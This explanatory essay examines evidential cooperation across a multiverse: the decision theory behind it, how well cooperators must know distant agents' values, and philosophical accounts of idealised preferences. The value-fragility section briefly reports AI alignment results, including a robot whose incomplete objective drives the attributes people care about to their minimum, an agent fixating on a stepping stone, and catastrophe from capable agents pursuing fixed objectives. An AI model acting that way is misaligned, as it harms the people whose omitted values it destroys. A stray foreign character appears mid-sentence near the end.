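# Knowing the values of distant civilisations: idealised preferences and cooperation across a multiverse

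## Cooperation with agents one can never meet

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory that agents on Earth can exchange favours with civilisations so distant that no signal will ever pass between them. Each agent promotes the others' values in its own region and takes its decision to do so as evidence that the others, who reason in the same way, are doing the same. Oesterheld (2017) gave the idea its first full treatment in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, under the older name of multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR).

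Doing someone a favour requires some idea of what they want. The proposal therefore depends on knowledge that looks hard to get. One must know what agents value without ever observing or questioning them, and whether to serve the values they hold or the ones they would hold with full information and more time to think.

### The donation game

The argument starts from a game that Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes playing with twenty friends. In Oesterheld's version, which simplifies the payoffs, twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C (for cooperate) or D (for defect) without consulting one another. Answering C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. They play once, and each cares only about her own bank balance.

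Suppose that k of the other nineteen send a C. A player who sends C then gets 2k dollars, and one who sends D gets 2k + 5. D comes out $5 ahead whatever k is, which is what game theorists mean when they say that D dominates C. But if all twenty reason this way, each goes home with $5, whereas twenty C's would have brought each of them 19 × $2 = $38. (The best result for any single player is $43, as the only defector among cooperators.)

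If the other nineteen are exact copies of the player, deciding in exactly the same circumstances, she still has no influence on them. But she cannot be the only one to defect, because any reasoning that leads her to D also leads them to D. She can therefore only receive $38 or $5. Oesterheld then gradually relaxes the assumption that the others are exact copies. A copy who has lost one childhood memory, or who reads the letter in another typeface, will almost surely still make the same choice as the player. A stranger who only thinks about odd puzzles in a similar way will do so less reliably.

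Hofstadter compares the players to two schoolchildren in different counties who each divide 507 by 13. Neither affects the other, but a child who gets 39 knows that the other will get the same answer if they divide correctly. He called reasoners who take this into account superrational. Superrationality is the idea that agents who reason alike should cooperate, because each one's choice is evidence of what the others choose.

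The correlation need not be perfect. Let p be the probability that another player cooperates given that one cooperates, and q the probability that she cooperates given that one defects. The expected payoff is 38p dollars for C and 38q + 5 dollars for D, so C is better when p − q exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. With fewer players, the correlation must be stronger. Oesterheld considers a two-player case where each agent can either keep a small reward or give the other a larger one. If their choices match 80 per cent of the time, giving is better only when the gift is worth more than five thirds of the reward the giver forgoes.

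Hofstadter's own trial showed that bright people working alone on the same puzzle need not reach the same answer. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated. Some of the six had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. The split does not measure how strongly the players' choices correlate. Oesterheld himself doubts that real agents are often as similar as the thought experiments assume.

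### Causes and evidence

Decision theorists disagree about whether the correlation should count at all. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they bring about. A player's letter has no effect on what the other nineteen choose, so CDT recommends D even against exact copies. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how well things are likely to go given that the agent performs them, so the link between her choice and the others' choices matters. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that she would also take a second box containing $1,000. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, while CDT recommends taking both because her choice can't change what the closed box already contains. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma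 (the two-player form of the donation game) is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the other's choice in the role of the prediction. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds with José Luis Bermúdez's 2018 objection that players in the dilemma by definition know nothing of each other's choices, which contradicts the dependence between act and prediction that Newcomb's problem requires.

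ECL depends on the evidential side of this dispute, or a related view, being right. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists EDT, some variants of CDT, and functional decision theory as views that support it. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if she were settling what every instance of her decision procedure does. Ordinary CDT does not support ECL. A causal decision theorist who expects to be copied tomorrow has good reason to commit today to cooperating with the copies. But Oesterheld points out that this reasoning covers only agents modelled on her future self, which excludes distant civilisations.

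The condition is demanding, if professional opinion is any guide. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on a 2020 survey of philosophers. Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 per cent one box, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, the split was 73 per cent to 21 per cent (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). Most specialists evidently do not share Oesterheld's view that the arguments against CDT are much more convincing than those for it.

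### From twenty players to a multiverse

Superrationality rarely determines what people on Earth should do, even if they accept it, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices. In one of Oesterheld's variants, a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so the argument for cooperating fails. At greater distances, this sort of evidence is unavailable and there are more players.

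The second ingredient is the size of the world. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" broadly to mean any reality large enough to hold very many agents out of causal contact with one another, including a single infinite universe. Across so many agents, weak correlations could add up. If one's own cooperation raises the probability of cooperation by 1 percentage point for each of a billion others, one should expect ten million more of them to cooperate. In what follows, a "cooperator" is an agent who cooperates on superrational grounds and whose decisions correlate with one's own.

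Oesterheld illustrates the trade with two agents. The first wants only to reduce involuntary suffering, and lives in a region where little suffering remains. She can keep reducing it, which she values at 1, or help build a society of happy people who make art and pursue science, which is worth 100 to superrational agents elsewhere who care about such things. The second agent cares mainly about art and about how interesting things are. Her region already has most of what could interest her, but also a great deal of misery from wars, loneliness, the suffering of wild animals, and blood sports. She could relieve much of this misery while giving up little of what she values. Both agents do far better if each helps the other's values instead of serving only her own, because their efforts then go where they achieve more. If they think alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the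 second helps too.

*Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, advises an agent to help whichever value system she can help most, expecting that whoever is best placed to help hers will do the same. The agents therefore don't need to exchange favours in pairs. They can also value different things. If one agent can press a button for apples and another for money, and both want their reward equally badly, they face the same decision. The summary distinguishes ECL from acausal trade, in which two parties simulate each other's decision procedures to prove that cooperation by one ensures cooperation by the other. ECL requires no simulation, because an agent's own decision serves as a prediction of what the others will decide.

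A serious worry about those ten million cooperators is that an agent's choice is also evidence about distant agents who share her values. If she turns to helping others, they probably do too. In Treutlein's model, when the number of agents is large, what an agent does for herself in her own region hardly matters to her total payoff. A compromise benefits her if the gain from other kinds of agents cooperating exceeds the loss from her own kind cooperating, with each weighted by how common she should expect that kind to be among her counterparts. If she is certain that all her counterparts share her values, no trade is possible. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't, at least for humans and early AI systems. More agents would not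 solve this problem, since the gain and the loss would grow together.

Oesterheld argues for the contrary view by treating a decision theory as a method for reaching goals, whatever they are. Twenty sadists playing the donation game for hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate as twenty people playing for dollars. He adds that the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik both think non-causal considerations matter but hold quite different values. This seems enough to show that agents with different values can have similar decision theories, but not that their decisions correlate nearly as strongly as those of agents who share values. The size of the gains from ECL depends on that comparison.

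### One utility function for everybody

It is obvious what cooperating means in the donation game, where everyone faces the same two options, but not among distant agents with different resources and different wants. Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with cake. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and owns one cake of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and owns three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and owns one strawberry cake. If player 1 ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla, player 2 with one strawberry and player 3 with two vanilla, all three are better off. But infinitely many other divisions would also achieve this, and the players cannot talk to agree on one.

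His solution is for every cooperator to adopt a single yardstick, the compromise utility function. Write uᵢ for the utility function of cooperator i, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is by that agent's values. The compromise function u* is then a weighted sum:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Each λᵢ is the weight that cooperator i's values receive, and each cooperator would maximise u* in her own part of the multiverse.

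The reason for using a sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that u* and all the individual utility functions obey the usual axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and that whenever every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, u* ranks it at least as high. The second assumption requires little more than that u* not overrule a preference everyone shares. Under these assumptions, u* must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the individual functions, with no negative weights. The theorem does not determine the weights (it even allows an agent to put all the weight on her own values), and how to choose them remains in dispute.

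All cooperators need to use the same set of weights. If each gives extra weight to her own values, each will pass up chances to give another agent slightly more than she could get for herself, and together they lose. Oesterheld was moderately confident that such biased compromises always miss possible gains, but had no proof. Treutlein later showed, within his model, that cooperators reach an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing only if they all maximise the same weighted sum.

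A common yardstick would still be of little use if agents had to coordinate their acts across regions. For many values they don't. A utility function decomposes additively if it is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent's action a:

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ₁(a₁) + uᵢ₂(a₂) + … + uᵢₙ(aₙ)

Someone who wants as much total happiness as possible has values of this form, because a happy life adds the same amount whatever happens elsewhere. Someone who cares about average happiness does not, and neither does an agent who wants the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, to be proved or disproved somewhere. For her, the value of a new proof depends on whether another region already has one. If every cooperator's utility function decomposes, so does their weighted sum, and agent j only has to choose the local action aⱼ that maximises λ₁u₁ⱼ(aⱼ) + … + λₙuₙⱼ(aⱼ). She can ignore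 what the others are doing, but not what they want, because the sum includes terms from all their utility functions.

### Whose values can take part

A superrational agent can gain from the arrangement only if its values meet all five conditions that Oesterheld sets out.

1. She cares at least partly about states of the world. If she cares only about her own conduct or her own state of mind, distant agents have nothing to bring about for her. Someone who keeps strict rules can still qualify, for instance if she wants fewer murders everywhere as well as none by her own hand.
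2. Her concern reaches the distant regions where other cooperators live.
3. Other cooperators can work out her values in enough detail to act on them. For the idea to guide her own actions, she must also be able to work out some of theirs, or to influence later agents who can.
4. Others have the power to do something for those values.
5. Mutual help leaves everyone better off than no help.

The fifth can fail even when the correlation is perfect. Imagine two universes, one ruled by a queen who wants only paperclips and the other by a king who wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel, each knows of the other, and they use the same decision algorithm. For every ton of steel the queen turns into staples, she loses a ton of paperclips, and the king's matching favour only replaces it, so neither gains. If production also became more efficient with scale, splitting the steel between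 the two products would make both worse off, and each should stick to one product.

If resources have diminishing returns, both monarchs can gain from cooperating. Suppose, as in Treutlein's toy models, that the value of a resource grows with its square root. A hundred tons of steel in one universe is then worth √100 = 10 to the monarch whose product it becomes, and fifty tons is worth √50, or about 7.1. Working alone, each monarch gets 10. If both split their steel evenly between the two products, each gets 7.1 from their own universe and 7.1 from the other, about 14.1 in all. Oesterheld expects strictly zero-sum cases like the original one to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible. For example, the same citizens can be both happy and virtuous.

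That gain of 4.1 assumes that each monarch knows what the other collects. If each has only an even chance of guessing correctly, and a wrong guess is worth nothing, the even split yields an expected 10.6. Once the chance of a right guess drops below about 41 per cent, an even split is worse than no cooperation. Real cooperators can't ask each other, and what they need to know is far more complex than a preference for staples. CLR holds that even a crude model of the others' goals is enough for cooperation to start. Oesterheld also thinks that perfect knowledge is unnecessary, since people help one another every day without being able to describe even their own values in full. The third condition therefore leaves open how accurate a model of a stranger's values must be before acting on it helps the stranger, and which of her values the model should include.

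## How accurate knowledge of another agent's values must be

In Oesterheld's terms, cooperation requires a "usable model" of a stranger's values, not a "full map of extraterrestrial morality". A model is usable if acting on it benefits the agent it describes enough to justify what the cooperator gives up.

Even a neighbour's values probably can't be described completely. Oesterheld points out that humans don't choose consistently enough for anyone to infer a utility function from their behaviour. He traces this to evolution, which produced different preferences separately. Most organisms avoid harm and look for food, but holding grudges helps only social animals that can remember who wronged them. Preferences with such separate origins are unlikely to form a coherent whole. Even a complete model of a distant cooperator's mind would therefore not yield a neat list of what she wants.

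Even complete knowledge of another civilisation's values would not always be useful. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a civilisation whose members care only about their own species and whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, so a human could know their values perfectly and still have nothing to offer them.

### The threshold for helping

How good a model must be depends on how much an agent gives up by acting on it. Take two agents in the same position. Let b be what each gives up by helping, and g what each gains when the other helps. P(C|C) is the probability that the other helps given that one helps, and P(C|D) the probability that she helps given that one does not. The expected payoff is P(C|C) × g for helping and b + P(C|D) × g for not helping, so helping is better when

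g > b / (P(C|C) − P(C|D))

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the difference is 0.6, which gives the factor of 5/3 in Oesterheld's two-player case. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, call this difference "acausal influence", the amount by which one's choice changes the probability that the other cooperates.

The formula assumes that help always does what the helper intends. Suppose instead, purely for illustration, that each party's help lands as intended with probability p and is otherwise worth nothing. (This extension is not Oesterheld's.) Every g then becomes p × g, and the condition becomes

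g > b / (p × (P(C|C) − P(C|D)))

If p is 0.5, the factor doubles from 5/3 to 10/3. Chi and Aldred introduce the subject with a game in which each of two players can either take $1 or give the other $2. Their players are exact copies, so giving is better if more than half of the gifts arrive. With the weaker correlation of 0.8 and 0.2, and no gifts lost, giving has an expected payoff of $1.60 and taking $1.40. If half the gifts are lost, the payoffs are $0.80 and $1.20. At this correlation, giving is better only if p is above 5/6.

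A wrong guess about the other agent's values might also do harm, which would raise the accuracy required. If it still does some good, p is better read as the average share of the intended benefit that the agent receives.

Strictly, an agent's own payoff depends on how well the others know her values rather than how well she knows theirs. But Chi and Aldred argue that her accuracy still matters, because agents who predictably fail to benefit others give them no reason to cooperate. If she adopts the one-sided policy of cooperating only with agents who know how to help her, the others are more likely to adopt it too. Chi and Aldred recommend cooperating if agents on average know enough to make cooperation worthwhile for one another, and estimating that average by extrapolating from one's own competence.

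They expect agents to be fairly good at estimating one another's values. Humans can already make broad guesses, for example that agents who think about ECL would rather have more resources than fewer. They could make better guesses by thinking longer, becoming smarter or meeting aliens. These are only expectations, and nobody has measured p. Treutlein's model allows for this ignorance by treating ECL as bargaining between parties who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances.

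Inaccuracy can still matter when there are very many agents. Chi and Aldred's larger model has a million agents, of whom 10,000 share one's own values. Each agent can defect, producing $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate, producing $3 worth of value spread evenly over what everybody values. One's own choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same by 0.002 if that agent shares one's values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. Defecting then adds about $21 worth of what one values and cooperating adds about $30, of which $29.70 comes from agents with other values.

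Suppose, again only as an illustration, that only a fraction p of what those other agents intend to benefit one's values actually does. Cooperating then adds about 0.63 + 29.7p dollars, so it beats defecting only if p is above about 0.69. In a larger population with the same proportions, the gain and the loss again grow together, so the required p never falls below about 0.65.

### Why a near miss might be worthless

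In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a roughly right model of someone's values would not produce roughly what she wants. If it did, these thresholds would be easy to meet. He was writing about artificial intelligence, and his argument has four premises.

1. Human values have many separate parts.
2. For more than one of these parts, a future that lacked only that part would have almost no worth.
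3. The parts come from the particular history of human evolution, so other minds won't have them by default.
4. Valuable things come about because agents who value them work to produce them.

He concludes that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. They must also inherit what he calls "metamorals", which include the standards people use to judge whether a change in their morals is an improvement.

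Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with nearly all human values except this one might find the single best experience and replay it forever. If the mind lacked only the wish for its feelings to be about something real, it might keep feeling that it had made a great discovery or found the perfect lover without having done either. If it placed no value on experience, it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this is possible. He does not claim that every omission would be so harmful.

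Yudkowsky argues that most possible agents would explore only as much as is efficient and then keep repeating the best option they had found. He is answering the objection that any successful mind must get bored, since a mind that never tries anything new will fail. In his view, humans want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way they evolved. A human helper could therefore give distant agents a lot of novelty they have no use for, and leave out something they want that no human would think of.

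Oesterheld restates the thesis for evolved beings in general, saying that resources produce almost nothing of value to such a being unless its own morals guide their use in detail. If this is true, p is close to zero for any guess humans could make now.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about single omissions. Carlsmith (2024) gives a more general version in *Value fragility and AI takeover*: if two agents' values differ slightly after reflection, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will be worth little to the other. Carlsmith's earlier essay *An even deeper atheism* discusses Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of slight difference. Each example removes a whole part of the value system, and an error of degree might do much less damage.

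The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimises for the measure. Two utility functions may rank familiar options in much the same way. But a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of options, where the two rankings may differ so much that the best option by one is no better than a random option by the other. Carlsmith does not regard this argument as airtight, because it does not explain when and why the rankings diverge.

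Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result of this kind for omissions. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective covers only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can always do better on its objective by diverting resources from the attributes its objective omits. If the process settles down, those attributes end up at their lowest possible levels. In a content recommendation example, the person values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Optimising for any two of these raises the person's total utility at first but eventually leaves it lower than at the start. The loss can be arbitrarily large if the neglected attributes can fall far enough.

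The boredom case has the same structure, except that the robot controls everything the person cares about, while a distant helper controls only her own region. If the stranger's values simply add up across regions, a failed favour can't damage what the stranger has at home. It would usually only waste the helper's resources.

Wrongly adding something to an account of an agent's values can do as much harm as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at a stepping stone or move on to its real goal, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If its objective gives the stepping stone one twentieth of the goal's reward, the best policy by that objective is to stay there. This is one constructed case, but people guessing at strangers' values could easily make the same mistake of treating a means as an end. Nearly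 every agent wants resources as a means to something else, so a helper who took them to be the end would accumulate them to nobody's benefit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure how many bits of information an objective contains about a person's true preferences. They argue that if a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed objective about outcomes, the objective would need an impractically large number of bits to avoid catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right limits on its capabilities produces valuable outcomes from an imperfect objective. The accuracy a helper needs therefore depends on how hard she optimises. A civilisation that relieves some misery while mostly pursuing its own projects can use a much cruder model of another agent's values than a civilisation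 that rebuilds whole galaxies to satisfy them.

### Oesterheld's replies

Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile, but not that they are as fragile as Yudkowsky claims. He notes that Yudkowsky doesn't specify how fragile values are or how accurately they must be inherited. This criticism is fair, but it gives no reason to think that a human guess about aliens' values would be accurate enough.

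Carlsmith shows that some value systems are much less fragile than others. An agent who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a future built by an agent who wants as many as possible. People who mainly want to prevent suffering would be comparatively content with a world of paperclips, staples or rocks. Values that people hold in an abstract form may also be less fragile than detailed ones. So p varies among cooperators, and help aimed at easily satisfied values is more likely to succeed.

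Oesterheld also argues that one outcome can be far better than another even if both lack important parts of what someone values. Yudkowsky's world of endlessly repeated happiness may be boring, but Oesterheld thinks it is much better than a world of suffering and unethical behaviour with nothing good to make up for it. He concedes that this judgement may reflect his own values, which are mostly about welfare and give strong priority to preventing suffering.

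Being better than a world of suffering doesn't show that the repetitive world has any value, because an empty world is also better than one of suffering. To justify cooperation, a flawed favour has to be better for the recipient than no favour, and by enough to meet the threshold. This seems most plausible when the favour removes something the recipient hates, because the helper doesn't need to understand what she would put in its place.

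People help one another every day, which offers some support for Oesterheld. Carlsmith observes that the extremal Goodhart argument has no built-in limit and would seem to apply between humans too. Several of his friends endorse values that allow for endless repetition of the best experience, or for blissful lives without contact with reality. If the argument held without restriction, these friends' ideal futures would be as worthless to Yudkowsky as a universe of paperclips. Carlsmith doubts that the situation between people is that bad, and would not be surprised if many other people's optimal futures were "pretty great" by his own standards.

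But this evidence is limited, because humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of thinking, mostly help each other in small ways, and can complain when the help is wrong. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot can be useful if the person updates its objective from time to time, but distant cooperators can't send each other corrections.

Oesterheld considers a third point more important: the main difficulty with AI is making the system care about human values at all, and it might not care even if it knew them perfectly. A cooperator already sincerely wants to help, so all she might lack is knowledge of others' values.

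This removes one half of the problem, though perhaps the easier half in this setting. Unlike an engineer, who can ask people what they want, a cooperator has to work out the values of agents she will never observe. A favour that lacks the one thing its recipient needed is equally worthless whether the helper didn't know or didn't care. But the motive matters over time. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom has no reason to fix the omission, since by its own standards nothing is missing, whereas a cooperator who learns that her model was wrong has good reason to correct it. She also has no reason to push a model she knows is crude to the extremes where, according to the extremal Goodhart argument, small errors become fatal.

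### Isolated targets and filled regions

Oesterheld's remaining reply is that cooperators don't have to benefit any particular species. People who build an AI usually want it to hold the values of one species or group, but a superrational cooperator only needs to know that she is benefiting many other superrational agents.

How much easier this makes her task depends on how the values of evolved agents are distributed. Oesterheld draws two pictures of "value space", in which similar value systems lie close together. In one, widely held value systems form small, isolated clusters, separated by goals that hardly anyone holds, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A helper who narrowly misses a cluster therefore helps almost nobody. In the other, widely held value systems occupy one compact region, more densely in some parts than in others. A helper who misses her target there still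 benefits cooperators whose values are slightly different from the ones she had in mind.

Neither picture is based on data. Oesterheld acknowledges that the placements on his map of clusters have no factual basis. Even for humans, only a few such maps exist, the best known being the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map of the world.

He guesses that values on each planet cluster around religions, nations and political camps, with some agents in between. On Earth, many people hold many of the Bible's moral views, and many hold many of the Quran's, but presumably far fewer hold a mixture. He thinks these combinations of values are partly accidents of history. Elsewhere in the multiverse, the Bible may require fasting during Ramadan. If the multiverse is large enough, all such variations exist somewhere, and he thinks they are probably no less common than the two clusters on Earth. That last claim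 is doubtful, since some combinations may recur because they suit the minds and societies that hold them, and the gaps between combinations may recur for the same reason.

An invented example shows how much the distribution could matter. Suppose value systems lie along a line. A helper aims at one of them with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and her help is useful only to agents within 0.1 of where it lands. If her target is isolated, she succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. With the correlation used earlier, the benefit would have to be about 21 times what she gives up, which might well tempt her to go back to serving her own values. To succeed half the time, she would need a standard deviation of about 0.15. If values had two independent parts and she had to get each within 0.1, her chance of success with the original standard deviation of 1 would be about 0.6 per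 cent.

If agents fill the line evenly for a long way on either side of the target, help is useful to someone wherever it lands. Each agent misses out on some help meant for her but receives some meant for her neighbours. On average these balance, so the factor stays at 5/3.

However, the compact region has the advantage only if its inhabitants are not spread too thinly, because a favour that always pleases someone may still please too few cooperators. Suppose there are ten isolated value systems, each with a tenth of all cooperators. A favour with an 8 per cent chance of pleasing one of these groups pleases 0.8 per cent of cooperators on average. If the same cooperators were spread evenly over 125 neighbouring value systems, a favour that always pleased one group would also please 0.8 per cent.

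Carlsmith raises a related doubt about futures that many agents shape together. If none of these agents quite shares a person's values, it isn't clear that their variety helps that person. For someone who wants no paperclips, staples or thumb tacks, a universe containing all three is no better than one full of paperclips. Agents with similar values can help each other by accident only if their values differ by less than the error those values can tolerate. If values vary along one dimension and an error of up to 0.1 is harmless, 50 evenly spaced value systems cover a range of length 10. If values vary independently along ten dimensions, and each must be right to within 0.1, covering the corresponding region takes 50¹⁰ value systems, or about a hundred quadrillion. A large enough multiverse could contain them all, but each favour would then please only a tiny fraction of its inhabitants.

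## Idealised preferences and whether they are determinate

Even a helper who could model a stranger perfectly would have to decide which version of her values to serve. Oesterheld introduces the problem with a man called Steve, who is holding a glass of poisoned water. A thirsty woman who doesn't know about the poison asks to drink from it. Most people would say that Steve shouldn't let her. She wants to drink the water, but she probably wouldn't if she knew it was poisoned.

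Three things could count as her preference. Her stated preference, the one she expresses, is to drink. Her revealed preference, a term from economics, is the one an observer would infer from her choices. If Steve handed her the glass and she emptied it, her revealed preference would also be to drink. Stated and revealed preferences often differ, as when a smoker says she wants to give up and then buys another packet, but neither corrects for a false belief behind both. Her idealised preference is what she would want under improved conditions, in this case with one more piece of information, and it is to leave the glass alone.

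Stated and revealed preferences usually have the advantage that a helper can observe what people say and choose. They lose this advantage when the cooperator is too distant to observe.

The glass is an easy case because the woman wants to quench her thirst and stay alive both before and after she hears about the poison. She learns only that drinking won't achieve this. Oesterheld's next case, eating meat, is harder. Most people find it acceptable, but many know little about how much animal minds resemble human ones, or about conditions in factory farms and slaughterhouses. If this knowledge would turn them against meat, it is unclear whether someone who reduces meat consumption does them a favour. Moral arguments raise a further difficulty because they can change what people think they should do without giving them new facts about the world. One example is the drowning child argument, which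 compares a child in a nearby pond, whom almost anyone would wade in to save, with distant children whom a donation could save.

### Five accounts of the ideal judge

Philosophers who think that a person's good depends on her desires have mostly appealed to informed desires rather than actual ones. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges as the inspiration. On this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option is better for her, whatever other properties the two have. Later philosophers disagree about how to improve the judge, and about whether the improved judge wants things for herself or for the less informed person she started as.

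Roderick Firth's 1952 version is a theory of what ethical words mean. To call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can imagine all of them vividly, which Firth called being "omnipercipient". Its knowledge cannot include ethical facts, or the definition would be circular. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and otherwise normal. The observer is not an improved version of any one person. It doesn't choose a life for itself or advise anybody, and because it lacks personal attachments, it is a poor guide to what one particular woman wants.

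In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt started from the actual person and called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it could affect the desire. She relies on logic and on what the science and public evidence of her day support, and nobody adds value judgements or puts pressure on her. A desire that depended on a false belief should fade, and whatever remains is what she now wants for herself. One awkward result is that a desire too deeply ingrained for any fact to shift it counts as rational.

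Peter Railton (1986) turned the informed self into an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she knew herself and her circumstances fully and vividly and made no errors of reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. An informed person may want very different things for her actual self than for her informed self. For example, someone who knows every street has no use for a map, but she would want her uninformed self to carry one.

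David Lewis (1989) held that to value something is to want to want it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes she didn't does not value the drug. On his account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as completely as we can what it would be like. The people doing the imagining are deciding what to desire themselves, not advising someone less well informed.

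Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. The system would predict what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act on those wishes only where they agree. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. It is actually in box B, so his extrapolated wish is for box B. This example is like the poisoned glass, but the proposal goes much further, because it improves people's intelligence and character as well as their information, and includes the effects of their discussions with one another. The extrapolated people choose for the actual ones. Yudkowsky expected that the procedure might not give a clear answer. He called unpredictability in what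 someone would end up wanting "spread", and contradictions within it "muddle".

All of these accounts except Firth's, which isn't about any one person's wants, imply that the woman would not want to drink from the glass. They disagree about less clear cases. Suppose a childhood in poverty has left a rich woman with a craving to hoard money. No fact would remove the craving, and she would wish it gone however well she understood it. The craving is rational by Brandt's test, but on Lewis's account she does not value hoarding. Railton's adviser might want her to be free of the craving, or might conclude that resisting it would be worse for her than giving in. Yudkowsky's extrapolation would probably remove it, because she wishes she were a different sort of person. Whether giving her more money would be a favour depends on which account the helper uses.

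### Comparing lives from one point of view

Several of these accounts need a judge who knows what every available life would be like. In the mid-1990s, Connie Rosati and Sobel argued that there may be no such judge. One may have to live a life to know what it is like, and for some lives, already knowing the alternatives changes the experience. Sobel's example was Amish life, where part of what it is like to grow up in the community is having no experience of other ways of living. An adviser who tried Amish life after being a stockbroker would not learn what it is like for someone who has known nothing else.

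Amnesia might solve this if the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But the adviser must still have some particular character when comparing the lives. A sceptic who remembers years of devout prayer does not remember them as she experienced them when she was devout, and a believer would have the same difficulty with her sceptical years. Rosati argued that a person's traits and outlook affect what she can appreciate and how it moves her. An adviser able to appreciate every life might have too little in common with the original person to have any authority over her.

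Carlsmith takes this worry to an extreme in a 2021 essay on idealised values. Full information would require far more memory than any human has, so he imagines a version of himself with an optimal brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines that compute something he has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns that choosing it would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that he can't see, or has become an alien. He notes that it seems odd to ask what an ant would value with full information, or to consult a galaxy-brained former dog about whether to put the dog down, and it is not obvious why humans should be different.

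A less ambitious idealisation avoids some of these problems. Steve doesn't need to know how the woman would compare every possible life, because one fact about the water is enough. A helper could likewise correct only the mistakes that matter to the choice at hand.

However, learning more facts can move a person further from what she would want if she knew everything. If the woman learns only that the water contains poison, she refuses it. If she also learns that there is no other water for fifty miles and that Steve has an antidote, she drinks. If she then learns that the antidote no longer works, she refuses again. With n relevant facts, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of facts she could know, and her preference can change from one set to another. Modest idealisation is therefore safest when a helper has good reason to think that no likely fact would reverse the result. A helper has such a reason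 in most cases of poisoned water, but much less obviously when the不 question is someone's view of meat or of how a civilisation should develop.

### Why consult desires a person doesn't have?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks a more basic question. A subjectivist about well-being thinks that a person's having the right sort of desire for something makes it good for her, rather than merely indicating that it is good for her. If so, why consult the desires of an imaginary, better informed person instead of the ones she has?

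Enoch compares idealisation with maintaining a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because this makes the watch more likely to show the correct time. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no such reason, because every reading would be correct. Similarly, improving someone's desires makes obvious sense if desires are an instrument for detecting what is independently good, but subjectivists deny that they are.

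Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but actual desires give plainly wrong answers. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would make her miserable. Informed desires give better answers, but Enoch thinks the usual reason for preferring them depends on the assumption that the right answer already exists.

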